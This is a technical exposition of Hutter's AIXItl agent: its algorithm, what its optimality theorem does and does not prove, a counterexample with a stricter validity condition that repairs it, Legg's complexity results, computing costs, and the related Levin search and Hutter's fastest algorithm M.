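Other programs can check their own claims as they run. In each cycle, such a program looks for a proof that its current claim is not too high, and claims 0 if it doesn't find one. Hutter treats this as a special case of the general method. The program's code ensures that it never outputs an unverified claim, so it is easy to prove in advance that the program is valid.

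Two parts of the construction require that rewards never be negative. First, 0 is a safe claim only under this condition. If the agent could lose 10 units of reward, a program that claimed 0 might be overstating its value. Second, the construction approaches the value from below, and an environment program with negative rewards would reduce the total when it finally printed the history.

Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, remarks that only AIXItl needs this assumption and that the assumption is easy to remove. The natural method is to add a constant to every reward, large enough that none is negative. He proves that this does not change which actions his own agent chooses, but that agent uses only environment programs that always finish computing. The universal prior also includes worlds that end. A constant bonus in every cycle gives the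 agent an extra reason to keep such a world going, so adding the constant may change its actions.

### The nine steps

In the notation used here, Hutter's algorithm runs as follows:

1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it encodes a proof that some program $p$ is a valid approximation. Keep $p$ if it does.
2. Discard every program longer than $l$ bits.
3. Put a timer on each remaining program. If it hasn't output a claim and an action within $t$ steps in some cycle, stop it and substitute a claim of 0 and an arbitrary action.
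4. Set $k$ to 1.
5. Run every remaining program on the actual history.
6. Select the program with the highest claim $w_k$.
7. Perform that program's action $a_k$.
8. Receive the percept $e_k$ and the reward $r_k$.
9. Add 1 to $k$ and return to step 5.

The first three steps happen only once, before the agent acts, and produce a fixed list of programs. From then on, the agent only runs these programs and compares their value estimates. The algorithm never evaluates the universal prior $\xi$, which appears only in the proved statement that a program's value estimates never exceed its value under $\xi$.

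The proof search in step 1 comes before the limit on program length in step 2 because there is no general method for deciding whether a given program has a proof of any length. It is easy, however, to check every string of a fixed length. A proof about $p$ also has to mention $p$, so it is normally much longer than $p$. Checking strings of $l_P$ bits can therefore turn up programs longer than $l$ bits, which step 2 removes.

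In step 5, each program continues from where it was at the end of the previous cycle and reads only the latest action and percept, so it can build on earlier work. The comparison for the time-limited prior didn't allow this. Hutter's first report doesn't mention this continuation in its list of steps, although its theorem already refers to incremental programs. He added it in the second report and kept it in later versions.

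He also changed step 3. In both reports from 2000, a program's output counted only if the program stopped within $t$ steps. Later, the program only had to output its claim and action within that limit. This suits incremental programs better, since they are supposed to continue running in the next cycle.

Step 6 avoids AIXI's trouble with ties. The claims in AIXItl are numbers that the programs have already written out in at most $t$ steps. These numbers have finitely many digits, so a machine can always determine whether one is larger or they are equal. If they are equal, it can follow either program.

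All three bounds affect which programs the agent can follow. If $l_P$ stays fixed, the agent checks at most $2^{l_P}$ proofs and keeps at most that many programs, however large $t$ and $l$ are. In his second report from 2000, Hutter stated that the agent's behaviour converges to AIXI's as $t$ and $l$ grow. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he writes more cautiously that he expects convergence "in some sense" when all three bounds grow.

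Hutter sees a resemblance between AIXItl and human deliberation. People think of several possible reactions, estimate the consequences of each as well as they can in the time available, and choose the one that looks best. He concedes that AIXItl does this very inefficiently, because it finds its proofs by blind search and tries every short program. AIXItl also disregards any estimate that doesn't come from a program with a proof, whereas a person can act on a plan when fairly sure it will work.

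### One cycle with four programs

Suppose that the agent can go left or right, and consider four programs of at most $l$ bits. Programs A, B and D each have a proof of validity of at most $l_P$ bits, but program C doesn't. Assume that no other program has a claim above 5.

| Program | Proof of validity | Result of running it for $t$ steps | Claim that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | "left", claim 5 | 5 |
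| B | yes | "right", claim 7 | 7 |
| C | no | "left", claim 9 | none |
| D | yes | nothing yet | 0 |

AIXItl follows B and goes right. The row for C shows what C would have output if the agent had run it, but step 1 never put C on the list, so C's claim of 9 doesn't affect the agent's choice. That claim may be far too high, or it may be correct but hard to prove. If the shortest proof that C is valid has $l_P + 1$ bits, raising $l_P$ by one bit would put C on the list, and the agent would go left.

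D loses because of the timer. It might have output a claim of 8 one computation step later, but step 3 had already set its claim to 0. Its arbitrary action has no effect as long as another program's claim is above 0.

The claimed values of 5 and 7 are only lower bounds. A's true value could be 12 and B's exactly 7, which would make A the better program to follow. AIXItl would still follow B, because it compares the programs' claimed values, not their true values. The theorem about AIXItl uses the same comparison.

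After the agent goes right, it receives a percept and a reward and passes them to A, B and D. A's input now records that the agent went right, although A's output was "left". Suppose A's next claim is 4, B's is 3, and D outputs "left" in time with a claim of 6. The agent then follows D, even though it followed B in the previous cycle and D missed that cycle's deadline.

All the claims in this second cycle are lower than B's winning claim in the first, but the agent's prospects haven't necessarily worsened. One cycle's reward is already in the past, and the new percept may have contradicted some environment programs, whose weight then drops out of every program's value. Claims tend to shrink as the history grows because the value isn't divided by the remaining total weight, but only the comparison between programs within the same cycle matters.

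### What the limits apply to

Descriptions of AIXItl often apply the limits $t$ and $l$ to the wrong programs. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, describes AIXItl as a version of AIXI that "only considers hypotheses of length l that run for less than time t". In AIXI, the hypotheses are the environment programs. Katayama likewise writes that AIXItl limits the length of the environment's description and its computing time per cycle, and cuts off each candidate environment at a timeout. Both descriptions fit the agent with the time-limited prior, which Hutter had rejected.

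| | Agent with the time-limited prior | AIXItl |
|---|---|---|
| Programs limited to $l$ bits and $t$ steps | environments | policies |
| Environments that count towards value | only those within the limits | all that fit the history |
| How the agent chooses | highest expected reward under $\xi^{tl}$ | action of the program with the highest claim |
| Role of proofs | none | each policy needs a proof of at most $l_P$ bits |

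The notation may have encouraged the mistake, because Hutter's first report used the same symbol, AI$\xi^{tl}$, for both agents within a few pages. A reader who stopped at the formula for the time-limited prior would naturally conclude that it defined the agent described in the abstract. Hutter's later name, AIXItl, distinguishes the two only slightly.

Katayama argues that a limit on program length may cause problems if the size of the universe isn't known in advance. This is a fair objection to the time-limited prior, which gives no weight to an environment whose shortest description is longer than $l$ bits. AIXItl doesn't limit the length of the environment's description. Its bound $l$ restricts the policies that the agent can run, so a complicated world may still be a problem for AIXItl if no short policy does well in it.

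Katayama also says that the papers on AIXItl ignore the difficulty of calculating with real numbers. AIXItl's final choice avoids this difficulty because the agent only compares numbers that programs have written out in full.

A policy limited to $t$ steps can't fully simulate a slow environment within a cycle, so the limits indirectly restrict which hypotheses the agent can use. But a claim can also be supported without simulation. Hutter mentions the digits of $\pi$, which a short program can calculate slowly and a longer one quickly. If a proof shows that the two programs give the same digits, one can learn the slow program's output without running it.

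Suppose that an environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent correctly names the next digit of $\pi$. Suppose also that the shortest program for this environment has 100 bits and takes more than $t$ steps per digit, while a faster program has 300 bits and takes at most $t$. If $l$ is at least 300, the time-limited prior includes the fast program with a weight of $2^{-300}$ and excludes the slow one. The universal prior includes both, and the slow program's weight of $2^{-100}$ is larger than the fast program's by a factor of $2^{200}$. A policy in AIXItl can calculate the digits by the fast method and still base its claim on the slow program's weight, provided that the proof of its validity covers the step from the fast method to the slow program.

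The same applies to environments for which no fast program exists. A policy can claim reward in them if one can prove, without simulating them, that its actions earn at least that much. The chemistry of biomolecules may be too slow to compute for the time-limited prior, but it keeps its full weight in the values that limit the claims in AIXItl.

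## Read what the theorem proves

Hutter's claim that AIXItl is optimal rests on Theorem 14 of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. In the notation used here, Hutter's theorem is as follows. Let $p$ be any program that outputs an action and a claimed reward in each cycle, and suppose that

1. $p$ is at most $l$ bits long,
2. $p$ takes at most $t$ steps per cycle, and
3. there is a proof of at most $l_P$ bits that $p$ is a valid approximation.

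Then AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than $p$. AIXItl's code is $O(\log(l\cdot t\cdot l_P))$ bits long. Its setup takes $O(l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P})$ steps, and each cycle takes $O(2^l\cdot t)$ steps.

Readers who see only the abstract are likely to misunderstand this. Hutter mentions $t$ and $l$ there but not the proof in condition 3. He also uses "effectively" as a technical term, which most readers will take to mean "for practical purposes". In the introduction he drops the word and calls AIXItl "superior to any other time t and length l bounded algorithm". In 2012, he called it "still provably optimal".

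### The order of claimed rewards

Let $H$ be a history, and let $w_k^p(H)$ be the reward that $p$ claims in cycle $k$ after that history. Hutter calls $p$ effectively more or equally intelligent than another program $p'$ if

$$w_k^{p}(H)\;\ge\;w_k^{p'}(H)\qquad\text{for every cycle } k \text{ and every history } H$$

The definition compares only the programs' claims, not the rewards they go on to earn. It also leaves many pairs of programs unranked. If $p$ claims more after one history and $p'$ claims more after another, neither is effectively more intelligent than the other. Hutter's plainest wording is in his December 2000 report, where he writes that the algorithm "has always higher rating than any such p" (strictly, higher or equal).

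To apply the definition to AIXItl, we have to assign AIXItl a claim, because the algorithm outputs only an action. The natural choice is the claim of the program it follows, which is the highest claim on its list.

The proof is then short. Every program that meets the three conditions is on the list, and the highest claim on the list is at least as high as any of theirs. The proof search finds $p$ because of condition 3, the length check keeps it because of condition 1, and the timer never changes its output because of condition 2. Hutter only remarks that the theorem is "easy to see".

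This argument never uses the fact that the programs are valid. Suppose Hutter had admitted every program, including the one that always goes left and claims a trillion. AIXItl would follow whichever program made the wildest claim, and the theorem would still hold, with the same proof. Any consequence for rewards must therefore come from the validity condition, which keeps each claim at or below the program's true value. If $p_k$ is the program that AIXItl follows in cycle $k$, and $p$ is any rival covered by the theorem, then

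$$V_\xi^{p_k}(H)\;\ge\;w_k^{p_k}(H)\;\ge\;w_k^{p}(H)$$

So if AIXItl followed $p_k$ from now until the horizon, its value under $\xi$ would be at least as high as the rival's claim. This does not guarantee that AIXItl earns more than the rival, because the rival's true value may be far above its claim and AIXItl may drop $p_k$ in the next cycle.

The comparison also starts from AIXItl's history. If AIXItl has played a chess game into a lost position, the theorem compares what the programs claim in that position. A rival that had played from the first move might be winning by now, but the theorem doesn't cover that game.

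### Length and memory

The theorem limits the length of a rival's code, not its memory, although Hutter's web page for the conference version of the December report still describes $l$ as a limit on "space".

The time limit restricts memory indirectly. A Turing machine writes at most one cell on each tape per step, so a program can fill at most $t$ new cells per tape in a cycle. The program keeps its work tapes between cycles, so after $k$ cycles it may have filled $k\cdot t$ cells per tape. With a limit of a million steps per cycle, a 300-bit program could fill a billion cells on each tape in 1,000 cycles. A rival's memory therefore has no fixed limit unless its lifetime is fixed too.

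AIXItl needs much more memory than any single rival, because it must keep the work tapes of every program on its list. If $N$ programs remain after the setup, together they may fill up to $N\cdot k\cdot t$ cells per tape, and $N$ can be about $2^l$. This memory use can't be inferred from the length of AIXItl's code, which grows only with the logarithm of the bounds.

A true memory limit would be easy to add. The algorithm could stop any program that used more than $s$ cells and set its claim to 0, as it does with programs that run out of time. The one-line proof would then cover all rivals that stay within $s$ cells. But AIXItl would still need about $N\cdot s$ cells, so the proof wouldn't show that it makes the best use of a given amount of memory.

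### Higher claims and lower rewards

Hutter's theorem doesn't establish the claim he makes later in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that, apart from needing extra computing time, AIXItl can do every job as well as the best agent within the limits $t$ and $l$. The following counterexample is new but uses only Hutter's definitions.

Suppose two cycles remain. Going left earns 1 in either cycle. Going right earns 0 in the first cycle. In the second, it earns 10 if the agent also went right in the first, and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, only one environment program fits the history, and all values are in units of its weight. Program P always goes right, and program R always goes left.

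| Cycle | P's claim | P's true value | R's claim | R's true value | AIXItl | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 | follows P, goes right | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | follows R, goes left | 1 |

AIXItl earns 1 in total. P would have earned 10 if it had chosen both actions, and R would have earned 2, so AIXItl does worse than either of them.

Both programs are valid because neither ever claims more than its true value. P always claims 0 in cycle 2, which can't be too high, and R's claim of 1 is never too high either. The theorem also holds, since AIXItl has the highest claim in both cycles. A version of P that claimed 10 again in cycle 2 would stop AIXItl from switching to R, but it may be too long or too slow, or its validity may have no short enough proof.

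In cycle 1, AIXItl claims a value of 10, but its true value is 1. An agent that switches between valid programs can therefore overrate itself even though none of those programs does. The loss here comes from changing programs between cycles, which Hutter considered harmless.

The timer can have the same effect as P's oddly low claim in cycle 2, even on a program whose claims are all correct. Suppose the agent has received a large number, the product of two primes, and earns the reward of 10 in cycle 2 by naming the primes, provided it went right in cycle 1. P goes right and claims 10. This claim is valid and easy to prove, because P will divide the number by 2, 3, 4 and so on until it finds a factor, and that method always works. But the division takes more than $t$ steps in cycle 2, so the timer stops P and sets its claim to 0, and AIXItl follows R for a reward of 1.

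The problem arises because AIXItl looks for a proof about the original program, which has no time limit, before attaching the timer. The proof therefore doesn't establish the program's value once the timer can interrupt it. P takes too long in cycle 2 to be among the programs the theorem compares with AIXItl, but its claim in cycle 1 still determines AIXItl's action. As a result, AIXItl does worse than R, which is among those programs.

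AIXI would also go right in cycle 1, and it would be correct to do so, because it has unlimited time to find the primes. AIXItl starts the same plan but doesn't have enough time to finish it. Raising $t$ lets it factor this number, but the same problem remains for larger numbers.

### A stricter condition on claims

A stricter condition repairs both versions of the example. Each claim must be covered by the reward that the program expects in the current cycle plus the claims it will make in the next. Let $a$ be the action that $p$ takes after history $H$, and let $Hae$ be the history extended by that action and a percept $e$. Write $r(e)$ for the reward that comes with $e$, and $\xi(Hae)$ for the total weight of the environment programs that reproduce the extended history. The condition is

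$$w_k^{p}(H)\;\le\;\sum_{e}\Bigl[\xi(Hae)\,r(e)+w_{k+1}^{p}(Hae)\Bigr],\qquad w_{m+1}^{p}=0$$

for every cycle up to a fixed last cycle $m$ and every history. The next claims need no further weighting, because the weights of the environments are already part of them.

P fails this test. Its reward in cycle 1 is 0 and its next claim is 0, so it may claim only 0 in cycle 1. AIXItl then follows R in both cycles and earns 2. If P can claim 10 in cycle 2, it may also claim 10 in cycle 1, and AIXItl follows it in both cycles and earns 10.

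Under this condition, AIXItl's true value is always at least as high as the highest claim on its list. The proof works backwards from the horizon. After the last cycle, all claims and values are 0, so the statement holds. Now assume that it holds from cycle $k+1$ onwards. Let $V_k(H)$ be AIXItl's own value, $w_k^{\max}(H)$ the highest claim, and $p$ the program that makes this claim in cycle $k$. Then

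$$\begin{aligned}
V_k(H)&=\sum_{e}\Bigl[\xi(Hae)\,r(e)+V_{k+1}(Hae)\Bigr]\\
&\ge\sum_{e}\Bigl[\xi(Hae)\,r(e)+w_{k+1}^{\max}(Hae)\Bigr]\\
&\ge\sum_{e}\Bigl[\xi(Hae)\,r(e)+w_{k+1}^{p}(Hae)\Bigr]\;\ge\;w_k^{p}(H)=w_k^{\max}(H)
\end{aligned}$$

The first inequality is the assumption about cycle $k+1$. The second holds because $p$ is still on the list in the next cycle, so the highest claim is at least as high as $p$'s. The third is the new condition. AIXItl may still switch from $p$ to another program in the next cycle, but only to one whose claim is at least as high as the claim $p$ relied on.

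The condition has to apply to the programs with their timers attached. Otherwise the program that factors large numbers would satisfy it, since it would claim 10 in both cycles if nothing interrupted it. The last cycle must also stay fixed. If the horizon moves as the agent gets older, which Hutter's formulas allow, the next claim could include rewards from a cycle that the current claim excludes.

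A program that plans with a fixed, finite list of environment programs meets the condition automatically. It calculates its present claim from the claims it will make later, so the two always agree. The same backward argument, applied to a single program, shows that any program meeting the condition is valid. One could therefore keep Hutter's algorithm but have it search for proofs of the stricter condition instead.

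The repaired guarantee compares AIXItl's true value with the values its rivals claim for themselves, so a rival that claims 5 but has a true value of 12 may still do better than AIXItl. "True value" means value under $\xi$, and Leike and Hutter showed that a ranking by this value depends on the choice of universal computer.

### Programs that cannot justify their actions

Hutter summarises the theorem by saying that if some or all AI problems have a computable solution, AIXItl is such a solution. He then lists limitations that considerably weaken this summary.

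Hutter concedes that AIXItl is superior only to programs that justify their actions with high claims. A strong chess program, for example, chooses good moves but doesn't estimate its reward under the universal prior. We can turn it into a program of the required kind by adding a claim of 0 in every cycle. This makes the program valid, and the proof of its validity is very short. If the program is within the length and time limits, the theorem applies to it but implies only that AIXItl's claim is at least 0, so AIXItl could lose every game to the same opponents without contradicting the theorem.

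To do better, the chess program would have to support a higher claim. It could, for example, contain a model of its opponent, check that the model fits the history, and play the rest of the game against that model. If it wins, it can claim the reward for winning multiplied by the model's weight. The model must run quickly enough, and a program that plays well from trained habits may not have such a model.

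Hutter doubts that sophisticated programs ever choose good actions without some process of justification. That is plausible for a chess program, which usually compares the positions that its moves lead to. But he acknowledges that such a justification may not translate into a good estimate of value under $\xi$ in a reasonable time. For example, a score can reliably identify the better of two moves without being a lower bound on the value of either.

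Another limitation is that AIXItl may follow a program into a situation for which that program is specialised, and a better program may then be unable to take over. Hutter compares this to chess, where it is hard to continue another player's game but easy to replace the player between games. He expects little trouble in environments made up of independent episodes. His concern, that a better program takes over too late, differs from the problem in the example of P and R, where a worse program takes over too early.

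Some efficient, valid programs may also have no proof of validity, or only proofs longer than $l_P$ bits. For example, a program might calculate its claims by a method that works only if an unproved mathematical conjecture is true. If the conjecture is true, the program never overrates itself, but AIXItl will ignore it unless a proof of its validity exists within the length limit.

### Convergence to AIXI

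In his first report, Hutter left open in what sense AIXItl approaches AIXI as the bounds grow. For a finite lifetime, however, his construction supports the precise claim that AIXItl's value under $\xi$ approaches AIXI's.

With finitely many actions and percepts, only finitely many histories are possible before the horizon. For any margin, large enough bounds admit provably valid programs whose claims come within that margin of the best possible value after each of these histories. The winning claim is at least as high, and since the winning program is valid, its action starts a policy almost as good as AIXI's. If this is true after every history, the total loss shrinks to zero with the margin. AIXItl's actions may still differ from AIXI's where two actions are equally or nearly equally good.

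This is consistent with the example with the prime factors, which shows what can happen at a particular $t$. For any fixed set of histories, a large enough $t$ gives the program time to factor every number that can occur in them.

Convergence also doesn't show how large the bounds have to be. On the universal computers that Leike and Hutter designed for their hardness proofs, no algorithm can calculate sufficient bounds for every lifetime and margin. Such an algorithm could be used to compute an ε-optimal version of AIXI, which they proved impossible on those computers.

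### Legg's theorem and the length of AIXItl's code

AIXItl's code consists of a fixed part, which includes the proof checker and the main loop, and the three numbers $t$, $l$ and $l_P$. If $l$ is 1,000, $t$ is a billion and $l_P$ is a million, writing the numbers in binary takes about 60 bits. These bits and the fixed part are enough for a guarantee that covers rivals of up to 1,000 bits, and a larger $l$ would add very little to the code's length. This is surprising because Hutter's doctoral student Shane Legg proved in *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008) that very general prediction programs can't be short.

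Legg measures the complexity of a bit sequence by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. The complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. The theorem is that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must have a complexity of at least $n$ minus a constant that doesn't depend on $n$.

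The proof uses the diagonal argument again, with a sequence whose every bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. The program that prints this sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a simple predictor always fails on some simple sequence. If a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, the sequence it fails on must have complexity above $n$, so the predictor's own complexity can't be much less than $n$. Legg gives the same proof in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* and points out that the result holds even for predictors with unlimited time, memory and data.

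Legg also constructed a predictor that is barely longer than the theorem requires. Most of its length is used to store the number of programs of at most $n$ bits that go on printing forever. In each cycle, the predictor runs all these programs until that many have printed enough bits, then uses one that agrees with the sequence so far. Without the number, it would have no rule for when to stop running the other programs. The number takes about $n$ bits to write down, and no algorithm can calculate it for every $n$, because that would solve the halting problem.

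AIXItl doesn't need this number because it has a timer, and writing down $t$ takes only about $\log_2 t$ bits. The timer also limits its guarantee to competing programs that finish within $t$ steps per cycle. Legg's theorem, by contrast, is about learning every sequence up to a certain complexity, however long the sequence takes to compute.

Legg proves that a time limit is also decisive for prediction. A single predictor of fixed length learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, prints the $n$-th bit in fewer than $2^n$ steps. After seeing $n$ bits, the predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each and follows the first one that agrees with those bits. Any other computable function that keeps growing could replace the limit $2^n$, so only sequences that take an extraordinarily long time to compute require a complex predictor.

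AIXItl makes up for its short code by running longer. Legg notes that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include computing time. One such measure, Leonid Levin's, adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time. With the figures above, the largest and slowest rivals score about 1,000 + 30 = 1,030. AIXItl takes about $2^{1000}$ times as long per cycle as one rival, so its running time alone adds 1,000 + 30 = 1,030 to its score, before we count its code. AIXItl is therefore slightly more complex than these rivals by this measure, even if we leave out its setup.

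Suppose that AIXItl faces the sequence built to defeat it, looks one cycle ahead and earns 1 for each correct bit. It always follows the program with the highest claim and is always wrong, so it earns nothing. Hutter's theorem still holds, because even if some program on the list predicts the sequence correctly, that program never claims more than the one AIXItl follows.

Legg also proved that in any consistent formal system that can express such statements, there is a limit beyond which no proof shows that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. If such proofs existed for arbitrarily large $n$, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it described. That predictor would then have a short description, which contradicts the theorem that it must be complex. Legg estimates that the limit is around $n = 1{,}000$ for reasonable choices of formal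 system and universal computer, and concludes that beyond some point, very general predictors have to be developed mainly by experiment.

AIXItl's proof search can still succeed because it looks for proofs of validity, not of predictive power. A predictor that always claims 0 has a short proof of validity, whether it is powerful or useless.

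## Add up the computing cost

AIXItl has to do a great deal of computing before its first cycle, and a great deal more in every cycle after that.

The setup is mostly the proof search. There are $2^{l_P}$ strings of $l_P$ bits, and the machine checks every one of them as a possible proof. It takes the formulas in order and looks each one up among the axioms. If the formula isn't an axiom, the machine searches back for two earlier formulas that imply it. This takes a number of steps proportional to the length of the proof, and the number of formulas can't exceed that length either, so one check takes about $l_P^2$ steps. In each cycle, the machine runs every program on its list for up to $t$ steps, and there are about $2^l$ programs of at most $l$ bits. Up to constant factors, the two costs are

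$$\text{setup: } l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}\ \text{steps}\qquad\qquad \text{each cycle: } 2^l\cdot t\ \text{steps}$$

Many programs can survive the proof search because, as with the chess program, adding a constant claim of 0 makes any program valid. If $c$ bits of code are enough to do that, and $l_P$ leaves room for the proofs, about $2^{l-c}$ programs of this kind alone get onto the list, so $2^l$ is not just a worst case. Hutter calls the factor $2^l$ unreasonably large and a well-known drawback of this kind of method, but does not discuss it further.

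### Some illustrative numbers

Hutter gives formulas but no values for the bounds. The values below are illustrations, with $t$ set to a million steps and the hidden constant factors to 1. The assumed machine performs $10^{18}$ steps per second, roughly the number of arithmetic operations the largest supercomputers perform per second.

| Cost | Bound | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle | $l = 40$ | $1.1\times10^{18}$ | about 1 second |
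| One cycle | $l = 60$ | $1.2\times10^{24}$ | 13 days |
| One cycle | $l = 100$ | $1.3\times10^{36}$ | 40 billion years |
| Setup | $l_P = 100$ | $1.3\times10^{34}$ | 400 million years |

These programs are tiny, since 40 bits hold five characters of text and 100 bits hold twelve. Even a machine a million times as fast could raise $l$ by only 20 bits in the same time.

With $l = 40$ and $l_P = 100$, the agent could act about once a second, but only after a setup that takes the time of about $10^{16}$ cycles. The setup usually takes much longer than a cycle because proofs are normally much longer than the programs they are about. Hutter concedes that the setup therefore takes far longer than all the cycles in any reasonable lifetime, and that this limits the practical significance of his time bound.

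The setup doesn't depend on the environment, so someone could run it once and copy the resulting list to any number of agents with the same horizon. Each of those agents would still need $2^l\cdot t$ steps per cycle.

### Rivals on the same machine

In the example with $l = 40$, AIXItl takes about a trillion times as long per cycle as any program in the comparison. A program that needs two million steps is too slow for the theorem to cover, even though the machine running AIXItl could run that program more than 500 billion times in each cycle.

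On a fixed machine, the two bounds also trade off against each other, because each extra bit in $l$ doubles the number of programs and halves the time available to each. At $l = 59$, the same machine could give each program fewer than two steps per cycle. The theorem therefore compares AIXItl only with programs that are very short or do almost nothing, unless the machine is vastly larger than the programs it is compared with need.

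Hutter doubts that any agent could stay within $t$ and still match every other agent within $t$. He reasons by analogy with prediction, where no computable prior can cover every computable sequence. He expects that, similarly, anything that covers all programs within $t$ needs more than $t$ steps itself, but he doesn't prove this for agents. The theorem also doesn't establish bounded optimality, which would require AIXItl to be the best program that its own machine can run.

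### What a long setup can buy

Hutter also uses the RSA example to illustrate the setup time. He admits that no practical setup time is long enough to find the two primes, but says that in theory a long enough setup would let AIXItl find them once and for all, after which decryption would be easy.

The setup ends before the agent receives its first percept, and therefore before it has seen the key, but the proof search can prepare for every possible key. For example, each program in a family could contain one large number. When a key arrives, each program divides it by that number and claims 0 if there is a remainder. If there is none, the program has both primes and can decrypt the message. If it also contains a suitable model of the environment, it can support a positive claim, and AIXItl follows that program.

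A common key size is 2,048 bits, with two primes of 1,024 bits each. The bound $l$ must then be more than 1,024, so AIXItl runs about $2^{1024}$ (or $1.8\times10^{308}$) programs per cycle. Dividing the key by every number of up to 1,024 bits would take about as many divisions. AIXItl decrypts the message, but it does at least as much work as trying every possible factor, and it repeats that work in every cycle.

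A short program keeps its work tapes between cycles, so it could also spread the divisions over many cycles and claim 0 until it had found the primes. At a million steps per cycle, this would take around $10^{302}$ cycles.

### Levin search

The factor $2^l$ is older than AIXItl. In 1973, Leonid Levin published a method for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring, where one multiplication checks an answer. The method, now called Levin search, runs all programs in parallel, gives each program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ a fraction $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of the computing time, and checks every output until it finds a correct one.

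Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, reproduces a short derivation of the running time by Solomonoff. The search proceeds in phases with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on. In a phase with budget $T$, each program gets $T\cdot2^{-\ell(p)}$ steps. As long as no program is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most $T$. Suppose that some program $p$ solves the problem in $t^*$ steps, including the check. It finishes as soon as $T$ reaches $2^{\ell(p)}\cdot t^*$. All the phases up to that point add up to less than $2T$, and $T$ overshoots the required budget by less than a factor of 2, so

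$$\text{total time} \;<\; 4\cdot 2^{\ell(p)}\cdot t^*$$

(Chedid has 2 instead of 4 because he assumes the last budget fits exactly.) Nobody has to know $p$ or $t^*$ beforehand. The factor $2^{\ell(p)}$ doesn't depend on the size of the input, and in this sense Levin search is as fast as the best program for the problem. If the best program takes a second, the search takes a few weeks when that program has 20 bits and more than $10^{22}$ years when it has 100.

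Chedid also describes Solomonoff's 1985 proposal to reduce this factor by reusing earlier solutions. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits consists of ten parts that the machine has already found for other problems. If 7 bits are enough to refer to each part, the new program needs only 70 bits, and the factor drops from $2^{1000}$ to $2^{70}$, or about $10^{21}$. This reduction is possible only if the machine has already solved problems whose solutions contain these parts.

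Levin search doesn't work for an agent, because an agent can't check an action as it would check a factorisation. Jürgen Schmidhuber points out in *Gödel Machines* (2003) that testing a single policy by following it could take the agent's whole life. AIXItl uses proofs for this reason. By proving that a claim is valid, it can learn something about a policy's future reward without following the policy.

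### The fastest algorithm for well-defined problems

While working on AIXItl, Hutter found a way to replace Levin's large factor with a small one. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, starts from a program $p^*$ that solves a problem, perhaps slowly, or from a formal specification of the problem. His algorithm, $M$, looks for faster programs that provably compute the same function. It divides its time among three processes:

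- Ten per cent goes to a search through all proofs. Whenever a proof shows that some program $p$ always gives the same output as $p^*$, and that its running time never exceeds some function $t_p$, the process adds $p$ and $t_p$ to a list.
- Another ten per cent goes to calculating the time bounds on the list for the actual input $x$, to determine which program has the lowest one. This process is a Levin search, in which each pair gets a fraction $2^{-\ell(p)-\ell(t_p)}$ of the time.
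- The remaining 80 per cent goes to running the program that currently has the lowest bound, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on. Before each run, the process switches to a better program if there is one. When a run finishes, $M$ prints the result and stops.

For every program $p$ with such a proof, Hutter shows that

$$\text{time}_M(x)\;\le\;5\cdot t_p(x)\;+\;d_p\cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x)\;+\;c_p$$

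where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate the bound $t_p(x)$, and

$$d_p = 40\cdot2^{\ell(p)+\ell(t_p)},\qquad c_p = 40\cdot 2^{\ell(\text{proof})+1}\cdot O\bigl(\ell(\text{proof})^2\bigr)$$

The factor of 5 comes from the repeated runs. If a program needs at most $t_p$ steps, the run that finishes it has a limit of at most $2t_p$, and all the runs together take at most $4t_p$. Since they get 80 per cent of the time, the total is at most $4t_p/0.8 = 5t_p$. Giving the runs a larger share reduces the factor to just above 4 but increases the constants $c_p$ and $d_p$. Hutter couldn't get it lower in the 2002 paper, although Schmidhuber gives the factor as $1+\varepsilon$.

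Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a faster one. $M$ avoids this difficulty by considering only programs with proofs of correctness and of a time bound, rather than trying to find the fastest of all programs.

Hutter's bound is strong only if the program's time bound is quick to compute. If a provably correct program has no such time bound, as Hutter says is the case for the travelling salesman problem, its own running time can serve as the bound. The middle term then becomes $d_p$ times the whole running time, which brings back Levin's exponential factor.

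### Multiplying matrices

Hutter's example is the multiplication of two $n\times n$ matrices. The standard method takes about $2n^3$ arithmetic operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen found one that takes $c\cdot n^{2.81}$ for some constant $c$. Given only the standard method, $M$ still needs at most about $5c\cdot n^{2.81}$ steps for large enough $n$, because its search eventually finds a proof of the correctness and speed of Strassen's method. Hutter adds that if an undiscovered method takes $d\cdot n^2\log n$ steps and has such a proof, $M$ already achieves $5d\cdot n^2\log n$ for large $n$, so we would have an almost optimal program without knowing the method it uses.

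The additive constant $c_p$ makes this useless in practice. Suppose, very generously, that the proof for the faster method has only 100 bits, and set the constant hidden in the $O$ to 1. Then $c_p$ is about $10^{36}$ steps, or 32 billion years on the machine assumed above. The standard method takes that many steps only when $n$ is about 800 billion. For any smaller matrix, it takes fewer steps than the upper bound guaranteed for $M$.

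For matrices of ordinary size, $M$ would almost certainly find no useful proof before it finished. It would run the standard method it started with and take up to five times as long as that method alone.

Hutter calls the constants "tremendous" and describes his result as a warning about $O$ notation, in which $10^{42}$ counts as $O(1)$. He says the evidence so far, including his own algorithm, suggests that the search for asymptotically fastest programs typically leads to programs that are slow for inputs of practical size.

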